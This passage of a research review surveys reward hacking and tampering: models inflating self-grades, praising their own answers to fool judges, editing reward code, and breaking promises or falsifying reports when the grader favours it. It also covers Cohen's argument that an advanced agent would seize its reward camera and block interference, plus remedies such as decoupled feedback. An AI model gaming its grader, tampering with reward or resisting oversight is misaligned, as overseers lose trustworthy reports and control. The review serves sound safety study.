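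In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon scored more than finishing the course could, but the grid version appears to work differently. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any training and earned an observed reward of 24.07, slightly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping back and forth. Its hidden reward was 48.42, compared with 0 for the trained models. Laps therefore earn at least as much observed reward as stepping back and forth, so a perfect optimiser would have no reason to prefer the latter.

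Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to too little exploration. The training method compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones. The models discovered the loop immediately, and it beat their other attempts, so they settled on it before trying a lap. Metoyer's agents also missed better behaviour that their observed reward would have favoured. But more exploration might not be enough in the boat race, because completing a lap beats looping by only about two points in 22.

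Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to the training. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the models from choosing the short path past the absent supervisor but did not stop them. Neither a longer record of their own moves nor a training method that credits individual steps helped. A small bonus for randomness barely changed the results in any world, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent.

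Missing instructions explain part of the untrained models' poor results. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told. The evidence is also limited because the 14B models had not finished learning in these two worlds when their runs stopped, and the models that showed the clearest looping after training are small by current standards.

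The scores in two more of the worlds are easy to misread. In one, a tile may shut the agent down, and the hidden reward measures whether the agent accepts this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward of 41.27, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. In the other, the observed and hidden rewards are the same, so no state misreports its reward. Several of the trained models still learned poorly and headed straight into the water, which ended the episode. They apparently took the water for the goal. Every step also carried a small penalty, so drowning early lost them less reward than wandering about.

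### Models that grade their own answers

A designer can also create overstating states by letting the agent report its own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, solved single-digit arithmetic problems and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Africa and Ting trained them under three conditions:

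- Control: the model answers, and an external measure of quality sets its reward.
- Honest: the model answers and then grades its answer from 0 to 1, but the external measure still sets the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model answers and grades its answer, and the grade is the reward.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

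Africa and Ting first prove a lemma about when an agent does best by manipulating its measurements. Suppose that one action, available in every state, always gives the maximum observed reward of 1. Suppose also that no honest action gives more than r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that always manipulates collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

and no policy can collect more. An agent that acts honestly once and then does as well as possible collects at most r + γ / (1 − γ). The difference is at least

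1 / (1 − γ) − r − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − r.

If honest work earns 0.2, one honest step lowers the agent's observed reward by at least 0.8, for any discount factor. The proof is short because the assumptions nearly imply the lemma. They hold almost by construction in the Selfgrade condition, since the model can write a grade of 1 under any answer. The lemma concerns the best policy for the observed reward, so an experiment is still needed to find out whether a model learns that policy.

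Within 500 rounds of training on summarisation in the Selfgrade condition, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. In CRMDP terms, the state consists of the article, the summary and the grade. A state with a poor summary and a grade of 1 overstates its reward, and any poor summary can be given that grade.

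Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflating a grade earned no reward. The link to reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation in Selfgrade, and the rest is overconfidence that was present without that link.

Part of that overconfidence may come from the measure. Africa and Ting scored summaries by ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so even a fair grader might rate it higher than ROUGE does. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the correct answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or slightly negative. Under Selfgrade, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20.

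Mistral-7B was an exception to the pattern of high grades and failed work. In the Selfgrade condition, where the reward was the grade alone, it inflated its grades on arithmetic but still answered about 75% of the problems correctly. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up, but correct answers earned nothing extra in this condition. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do single-digit arithmetic and nothing in the training penalised correct answers. If so, self-grading removes the pressure to do good work without necessarily destroying the ability.

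Africa and Ting call all of this wireheading. It fits sensor tampering better than reward function tampering, because the rule "the reward is the grade" never changes and the model controls the rule's only input. The designers gave the models in this experiment that control, so they only had to write a higher number. A model that had to gain control of the grade by itself would have a harder task.

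### Answers that praise themselves

Many developers train a language model with rewards set by a second model, called a judge. This is useful for tasks such as health advice, where no program can check the answer. The developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, in which criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total of all positive weights.

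When a judge scores a language model's answer, the answer is the state, the judge's score is the observed reward, and the answer's actual quality is the true reward. An answer is an overstating state if it claims to meet the criteria without doing the work and the judge gives it credit for the claim.

Persuasive wording can sway language-model judges even when nobody trains a model to exploit them. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models grade mathematical solutions that contained deliberate errors, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive sentences that did not change the mathematics. Across four judges and six sets of problems, a claim that an expert had validated the solution raised the average score in 18 of 24 cases, by a mean of about 2.5% in those cases. An appeal to the judge's own past assessments raised it in 22 cases, by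 about 3.6%. The largest increases were around 8%. Larger judges were not much more resistant, and warning the judges about persuasion helped only partly.

A rise of 2.5%, less than a tenth of a point on this scale, can matter in training, though it would hardly matter if the author of the solutions did not know about it. Common training methods score several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. They also rescale the scores within each group, so a small advantage can have a large effect if the answers are otherwise equal. A model that sometimes praises its own work will then learn to do so more often.

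Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by planting a bias of known size. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the reward

observed reward = judge's score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer openly praises itself and 0 otherwise. The judge's score without the bonus served as their estimate of true quality. The model learned to praise itself on both sets of training tasks. With the bonus, the observed reward kept rising while the score without it fell or levelled off.

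The damage carried over to separate tests, where the model did worse after training with the bonus than before any training. One set of tasks was about following instructions, and on a test of this skill the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bonus, and 23.7 after training with it. On a health test, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

On the instruction tasks, the model learned to exploit the false reward for self-praise at around step 478 of training, whereas it learned to exploit a bonus for certain words at around step 116. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the delay using the first 60 steps, when the odds of self-praise were only about half as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones. Learning to do the task may therefore have discouraged self-praise at first. The favoured words, by contrast, were slightly more common in successful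 answers. In two of eight experiments, which rewarded blessing phrases or a particular layout, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus.

A planted bonus of 0.5 is much larger than the effects that Hwang and colleagues measured. But self-praise also appeared in a training run without a planted reward for it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model before training it on a judge's scores. In the first, the model imitated complete answers by a larger model that could see the rubric. In the second, it wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. Both models then trained on science questions with rewards from the same kind of judge.

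After 600 steps of this training, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers from the first model and 1.7% of those from the second. These phrases referred to the rubric or described the answer's own correctness, structure or length. Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the judge grade the flagged answers again, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone:

| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
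|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matching next-word probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The researchers regraded only the flagged answers, so in the first row those answers must have lost about 0.57 on average. One question required a derivation in statistical physics. An answer from the first model described a derivation and included claims that the answer was thousands of words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it a perfect score of 1. The second model's answer contained actual equations and scored 0.648.

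The larger model had the rubric under both methods, so access alone cannot explain why only one method led to self-praise. The first model may have learned phrases about the rubric from the answers it copied, which would have given the later training something to reinforce. The regrading suggests that the judge could often detect missing content once the researchers specified what to ignore. But the search for phrases may have missed other empty answers, and the new scores still come from a judge that can be wrong.

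Besides rewarding self-praise, judges can give high scores to empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications when the required content is absent. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit". *Rubric Dropout* (2026) estimates how often a training judge is too generous by having a stronger model from a different family grade the same answers. The "overclaim fraction" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Of the measures covered here, it comes closest to counting the states that overstate their reward, but the stronger judge's grades are also only estimates.

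*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two failures. In the first, the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't. In the second, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the model learns to meet them at the expense of unlisted qualities, such as factual precision, relevance or conciseness. A better judge cannot fix the second failure, because the rubric itself is incomplete. In that study, the trained model beat the original when strong judges used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared the answers without it.

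The incomplete rubric is the same kind of failure as the boat race, where the scoring rule worked as written but did not reward finishing. Self-praise is harder to classify. The simplest description is that a fixed judge already overrates certain answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. Self-praise also resembles sensor tampering, because the extra sentences change the judge's impression of the work without improving the work, but the judge reads only the answer, so the model has no separate sensor to interfere with.

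### Reports from larger systems

Developers of larger systems have had similar problems in ordinary training. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite several teams that trained models on rubrics and reported unplanned failures, including needlessly long answers, flattery and self-praise. Çağatan and Zhao cite OpenAI's chat models, which became sycophantic in 2025, as an example of a learned reward that favoured the wrong answers. The state that overstates its reward would here be a reply that pleases the user more than it helps. Çağatan and Zhao also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which documented reward hacking in frontier models the same year.

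These cases show that the problem also occurs beyond small models and planted errors, but they provide less evidence than the experiments about how it arises. Çağatan and Zhao note that researchers usually find such behaviour by probing a model after training. Outsiders cannot repeat the training with a corrected reward, because the models are proprietary and too expensive to retrain. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from a false reward and how much would have appeared anyway, as overconfidence did in the graders in Africa and Ting's Honest condition.

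## Whether trained systems pursue the score itself

The boat that circled in the lagoon and the models that gave their own answers top grades all ended up in states with falsely high rewards. Those results do not show what the systems were aiming at, or whether they were aiming at anything. "The agent seeks high-reward states" can mean any of the following:

- *Reinforced habit.* Some behaviour led to high rewards in training, so the agent repeats it. The Q-learning robot stays in the shower because its table holds a high number for staying there.
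- *Planning towards predicted reward.* The agent has a model that predicts what each state will report, and it heads for the highest prediction. If the robot has learned that water short-circuits its sensor, it may go to a bathroom it has never entered.
- *A general aim of scoring well.* Training on many tasks has given the agent a tendency to work out how its performance is scored and do whatever scores highest. A robot like this would take the tendency with it from the house to an office with a different scoring rule.

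All three can produce the same behaviour during training and different behaviour in a new situation.

### Reward as a cause of habits

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning does not, in general, have reward as its goal. The argument concerned methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which use a reward to make a network more likely to repeat the computations that came before the reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and find the bin. If nothing in the network represented the reward at the time, the network had no reward-directed computation for training to strengthen.

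Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. That agent misses the reward if someone moves the coin.

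Turner also doubted that the convergence theorems apply to real systems, because a robot that kept trying every action in every state would soon wreck itself. So a robot may never try the action that gives it control of its reward. Once it can foresee that action's effects, it may have a reason to avoid the action. For example, if pressing a button would train a rubbish-clearing robot to keep pressing the button, the robot would clear away less rubbish after pressing it.

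Even if this argument is right, the robot can still get stuck in the shower without pursuing reward as a goal. Turner accepted that an agent that presses its reward button by chance early in training will become more likely to press it again, and suggested keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effect. The robot finds the shower by the same kind of accident.

One of Turner's premises is weaker for language models. Their training text covers rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already reason about what a grader will check, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. Turner later conceded this but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not by itself produce a system that reliably prefers tampering with its reward to completing its task.

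### Reward as something to investigate

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached a very different conclusion about a more capable kind of agent that works out what its reward depends on. In their example, which The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* also describes, a magic box accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward.

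So far, the agent's reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so either could determine the reward. The agent can test this by holding up paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent rules out the number on the box. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

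As with the mirror houses, past rewards cannot distinguish the two explanations. In this case an experiment can distinguish them, but the result will always support the camera explanation, because the reward physically reaches the agent through the camera. A better reward function would not solve the problem, because the box is never wrong.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

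1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not start out treating the explanation about the box as far more plausible than the one about the camera.
4. Testing costs little.
5. The agent's range of actions is wide enough that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
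6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest it is possible to win.

Some agents do not meet these assumptions. A chess program fails the third, because "winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and the people who run it. An agent that plans only for its next few rewards may fail the fourth, since a test would use up much of the time it plans for. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the second.

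Telling the agent that some rewards don't count may not help. Suppose the operators sometimes hold up a piece of paper themselves and press a button that means "ignore this reward". The agent could still explain the reward as whatever the camera sees, with one exception for when someone has pressed the button.

Cohen and Turner disagree mostly about the first assumption. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 rounds of each. A habit such as running to the right would fail as soon as the game changed, so to do well the agent has to treat the score as evidence of what each game requires. An agent that does this could also discover ways of changing the score it sees. But Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained system might just pursue its task, as Turner expects. The argument therefore doesn't establish whether training produces networks that investigate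 the source of their reward.

### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o3 pursues the score itself, using versions from four stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A model that pursues the score should change its behaviour when given new information about how its work is scored, while one that acts from habit should carry on as before.

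The researchers trained the models further on invented articles, memos and transcripts that described what various parties preferred, but not how AI systems behaved in response. Stating this information in a prompt would not be a good test, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it predicts the evaluators want.

For each comparison, the researchers trained two copies of a model. One copy learned that the automatic grader favours one coding style, such as double quotation marks, while users prefer the alternative. The other learned the reverse. The researchers gave the two parties opposite preferences because, in earlier trials that specified only one party's preference, models had inferred that the others shared it.

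If R is the share of programs that use style f, the measure is

logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive result means that the model sided with the grader. Odds make it easier to compare a style that the model rarely uses with one that it uses about half the time.

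The researchers repeated this for three matters of style and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law), which took 36 trained copies for each stage of o3. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Preferences among the other three parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general. However, of the four main sets of tasks, two showed a clear increase and two gave mixed results.

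A further experiment put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed the two. The model broke its promise in these shares of runs:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
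|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents, so the change came mainly from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

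The extra training described the grader without rewarding either choice, so reinforced habit alone does not explain these results well. The models used information about the grader to decide what to do, which is evidence that they plan towards predicted reward. The effect also appeared in arbitrary matters of style and across many different tasks, which suggests that the models aim to score well in general, at least in coding.

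The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It cannot show whether a model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check. The experiments did not test whether the models would tamper with their reward, which is the subject of Turner's prediction.

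In a separate check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their work. They gave these models and the originals the same documents, then measured how far each shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building a list in code. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

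Højmark and colleagues also looked for direct signs that models target their graders. In tests designed to elicit this, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%, so written reasoning seems to leave out some of the behaviour. They also report that Anthropic found internal representations related to the grader in Claude Fable 5. When the researchers steered the model away from these representations, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model was using information about the grader to earn reward, even when it did not write about the grader in its reasoning.

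### Why varied training may favour a general strategy

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, over separate habits for each task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

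A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment appears in 1% of attempts there, while reasoning about the grader appears in 0.01% of attempts in every environment. Both earn the full reward, and each success raises the odds of repeating that behaviour by the same proportion.

With a single environment, training reinforces the trick 100 times as often as reasoning about the grader, so the trick takes over first. If the same total number of attempts is spread over N environments, each trick gets only 1/N as much reinforcement, but reasoning about the grader is reinforced in all of them. With more than 100 environments, reasoning about the grader grows faster. If this reasoning were ten times rarer at the start, it would need ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* also finds that greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability,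 and that the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

These models explain how a general aim of scoring well could arise, but they do not show that it must. Reading instructions carefully also works in many environments, so training would favour that too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues did not compare varied training with narrow training, so their results do not show that variety caused the trend in o3.

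### From small cheats to larger ones

A model that learns to cheat in one setting may do worse things in another. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with loopholes, including one involving reward tampering and one involving self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Reinforced habit can explain that result, since the models were rewarded for those exploits.

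In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Then they gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had not had during training. The model edited the code to raise its reward in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials. A comparison model that had not been trained on the series never did.

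Training had never rewarded the model for editing this code, so the few cases where it did are some evidence that it had a general aim of scoring well. But the model did not tamper with its reward in more than 99.8% of trials, and Turner cited this rarity as evidence for the opposite view. The researchers had also designed the tasks to lead towards tampering, so the result shows that such a progression is possible, not that ordinary training would produce it.

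In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat in coding environments from the company's real training. They then trained it in those environments with reinforcement learning, and it learned to cheat. As cheating became common, the model also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but some misbehaviour in longer tasks remained.

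The sabotage did not earn the model a higher score in that test, so it is weak evidence that the model generally aims to score well. It does show that reinforcing one kind of cheating can change behaviour far outside the states where the false rewards occurred. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less elsewhere, so the same reinforced behaviour can generalise differently depending on the wording of the instructions. Højmark and colleagues caution that changing the instructions is only a partial remedy.

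### A state that training never included

Suppose a robot trained in a house without a shower moves to one where the shower falsely reports a reward of 1. If the robot acts from reinforced habit, the shower does not especially attract it, though it may wander in or mistake the shower for a room where it used to receive high rewards. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training ends before they are put to use from agents that continue to learn. If the robot enters the shower after its training has ended, the high reading does not change its policy, but if it is still learning, it may settle there as the Q-learning robot did.

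A robot that plans towards predicted reward will go to the shower if its model predicts a high enough reading. Suppose staying in the kitchen gives 0.9 a step, and the robot thinks the shower will always read either 1 or 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the kitchen is worth 9. Reaching the shower is worth 10 if it reads 1, and 8.1 if it reads 0 and the robot returns at once. The robot will try the shower if it gives a reading of 1 a probability p such that

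10p + 8.1(1 − p) > 9

which means a probability above about 47%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 8%, because a short test costs little compared with a long future of higher readings. The robot is safe only as long as its model predicts a low enough reading, and that prediction could be wrong in either direction.

Keeping the shower out of training gives much less protection against a robot with a general aim of scoring well. This robot would look for places with high readings, and it could learn about the faulty sensor from a manual, much as the late version of o3 changed its behaviour after training on documents about its grader. Years of good work in the kitchen would not rule out such an aim, because a robot that aims for clean dishes and one that aims for a high score will both wash the dishes as long as washing them scores highest.

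## Checking a state's reward from elsewhere

With decoupled feedback, the robot can receive a report of the shower's reward while it is in the kitchen and compare it with the reward reported in the shower. Everitt and colleagues added such feedback to their model and worked out when it is enough to identify the true rewards.

### Reports about other rooms

In this version of the model, an agent in state s receives a randomly drawn state s′ and R̂ₛ(s′), the reward of s′ as reported in s, instead of the single number R̂(s). The report is blank if s offers no information about s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where every report about another state is blank.

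An *observation graph* has an arrow from s to s′ if an agent in s can learn about the reward of s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only arrow points back to itself. Decoupled feedback adds arrows between different states, so an agent can learn about one state's reward from several states.

A misreporting state may now produce false reports about any state, including itself. Safe states produce only correct or blank reports, and at most q of the risky states produce any false ones. This assumption suits sensory faults, because water in the robot's microphone garbles whatever the robot hears in the shower but not in the kitchen. Some such limit is still necessary, because the impossibility theorem also applies here if every room can produce the same false reports.

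Suppose a house has only a shower and a kitchen, each worth either 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one of them misreports. In both rooms it hears that the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. If the true rewards were anything else, both rooms would have to be misreporting, so the robot can be sure of them. If each room reports only on itself, the same values leave three possibilities:

| Reports available | In the shower | In the kitchen | Possible true rewards (shower, kitchen) |
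|---|---|---|---|
| On both rooms | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |
| On the current room only | 0, blank | blank, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

The example works because the reports from the two rooms agree. If the robot were told in the shower that the shower was worth 1, but in the kitchen that it was worth 0, it would know that one room was misreporting but not which. With a report from a third room, it could identify the wrong one.

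### How many witnesses are enough

Theorem 19 in the paper gives the general condition. If the agent can get from any state to any other, and every state has either a safe witness or more than 2q witnesses in all, then some exploration strategy finds every true reward in a finite expected number of steps.

The agent can believe a safe witness. Without one, it takes a majority vote. If q is 2 and a room has five witnesses, at least three report the true reward, so the true reward gets a majority even if two false reports agree. With four witnesses, the vote could split two against two.

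The layout of a house can satisfy the condition for some rooms and not others. In a five-by-five grid, suppose each tile reports on itself and the tiles that share a side with it. A corner tile is then covered by three reports, an edge tile by four, and an interior tile by five. Three reports are enough if at most one tile misreports, but if two may misreport, a tile needs five, and only the nine interior tiles have that many.

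An agent can sometimes manage with fewer reports. Once it has caught a misreporting state, it can ignore that state's other reports and lower q by one. If q was 1, it can trust every remaining report.

Everitt and colleagues show that the learning time is finite by considering an agent that moves at random. Let D be the diameter, which is the expected number of steps the fastest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. Let |A| be the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

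1. By Markov's inequality, an agent following the best route to a given state arrives within 2D steps at least half the time.
2. A random agent happens to choose the same actions for 2D steps with probability 1/|A|^(2D). In each block of 2D steps, it therefore reaches the state with probability at least 1/(2|A|^(2D)), and the expected wait is at most 4D|A|^(2D).
3. On arrival, the agent hears about a random state, so it needs |S| visits on average to hear about a particular one.
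4. Adding up the waits for all |S|² pairs of witness and reported state gives a total of at most 4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³.

For a 5 by 5 grid with five actions and a diameter of 8, the bound is 4 × 8 × 5¹⁶ × 25³, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. At a million steps a second, that would take about 2,400 years. The bound shows that the time is finite but is useless as an estimate. It is so large because the proof counts only the chance of following one particular route, then adds up the waiting times as if the agent looked for one pair at a time. In the long run, a random walk on this grid spends equal time on every tile, so each of the 625 pairs comes up about once in 625 steps. Several thousand steps would usually be enough to see them all.

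Under the same conditions, the evidence-weighing agent's average regret falls to zero (Theorem 20), whereas with self-observation alone, average regret could come close to the maximum. The proof compares this agent with a simpler strategy that first learns the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, an established learning algorithm. The first phase adds a fixed amount of regret, and regret in the second grows roughly as the square root of time, so the strategy's average regret goes to zero. The evidence-weighing agent has the lowest expected regret under its own beliefs, which give every possible environment some weight. If its regret kept growing in proportion to time in even one environment, the simpler strategy would eventually have lower expected regret under those beliefs, which is a contradiction.

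### Which sources of information qualify

With ordinary rewards, each state's reward can be observed only from that state, so the condition holds only if every state is safe or none misreports.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) in 2016. In CIRL, the agent and a person act in the same environment, and the agent infers the reward from what the person does. If the person turns left instead of right, the states to the left are probably worth at least as much. The agent thus learns about states near its current one, but there may be too few states from which it can learn about a distant one.

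Researchers disagreed about whether such an agent could fall for a false report. Some argued that it was immune because it treats what it sees only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample, which fits the house as follows. In each room, the robot can go to the kitchen, go to the shower or let a person steer. When it lets the person steer in the shower, it always sees them signal that it should stay there, and half the time it ends up in the kitchen anyway. Two explanations fit:

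- The person wants the robot in the kitchen and signals accordingly, but the robot misreads the signal in the shower. The person's steering works half the time.
- The person wants the robot in the shower, and the robot reads the signal correctly. The person's steering fails half the time.

The person cannot influence where the robot goes from the kitchen, so all the evidence about which room they prefer comes from the shower. A robot that considers correct perception more likely than misperception will conclude that the person wants it in the shower, and will stay there. If the first explanation is true, the robot's regret is as high as possible.

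This counterexample is much more contrived than a short-circuited reward sensor, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary learners. But treating observations as evidence does not protect an agent if all the evidence about a state comes from that state.

Learning values from stories works better, because novels, news reports and fairy tales can describe almost any state to an agent almost anywhere, so the agent may receive reports about each state from many others. In one state, a faulty story channel could still give the agent only stories about the agent's own greatness, but reports received in other states would outweigh them. Occasional careful evaluation by a person can meet the other half of the condition, because the agent can return to a safe state, such as the laboratory, and ask what a situation it met elsewhere is worth.

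These favourable conclusions apply to sensory faults. If the person in the laboratory misjudges showering, or the stories share a prejudice, the same error recurs in every room and a majority vote will not remove it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need different assumptions. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as children do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgments.

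### Judging an action other than the one taken

Getting reward reports about random states would be wasteful in a large environment, because most would have little to do with what the agent was doing. Uesato and colleagues' method, *decoupled approval*, keeps the agent's current state and varies the action instead.

The agent learns from approval, a user's rating of how desirable an action is in the current state. The rating reflects the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise the rating at each step, not a discounted sum of later rewards. In state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy π. It carries out one, a, and asks the user to rate the other, k. It then makes k more or less likely according to the rating.

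Suppose the agent can either do its work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the average ratings are:

| Action rated | Same action taken | Action taken drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 10 | 5 |

If the agent always asks about the action it has just taken, only the button's rating gets the bonus of 10. If it chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and presses the button with probability p, both ratings gain 10p on average and work keeps its lead of 1. For example, both gain 5 when p is 1/2.

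The same cancellation holds for any number of actions. Let δ(s, k) be the rating that k deserves and c the bonus caused by the action taken. With θ as the parameters of the policy and α as the learning rate, the update is

θ ← θ + α [δ(s, k) + c] ∇ log π(k | s)

where ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the bonus contributes

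E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

to the expected update, apart from the factor α. The second term is always zero:

Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. A bonus that does not depend on k reinforces every action equally, so on average it changes nothing, though it makes individual updates noisier. If the agent rated the action it had just taken, c would depend on k and the expectation would not split into these two factors.

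For Q-learning, drawing the actions independently is not quite enough, because the policy changes during training. When the policy favours the button, the agent is more likely both to press it and to ask about it. Ratings of the button therefore tend to coincide with the bonus across training, even though the two draws are independent at each step. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about.

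They tested the correction in a two-action problem like this one, with 100 runs from random starting values. With the correction, the learner preferred the intended action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and without any decoupling, it did so in no runs.

### Collecting apples with movable feedback

Most simulated environments deliver rewards through a channel the agent cannot touch, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a method prevents tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world without such a channel. It stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Depending on which block it moves, the agent falsifies either the next reading or all later ones.

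Kumar and colleagues also separate evaluation from learning, which usually rely on the same reward. They use the true reward only to evaluate the agent, which can neither see nor change it. For learning, the agent's designer chooses some form of feedback, such as rewards, approval or demonstrations, and has to send it through the blocks. Researchers can therefore measure the agent's true performance even when it has falsified all the feedback it learns from.

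In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a locked door. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the feedback sent by more than 10. They compared several learners:

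| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
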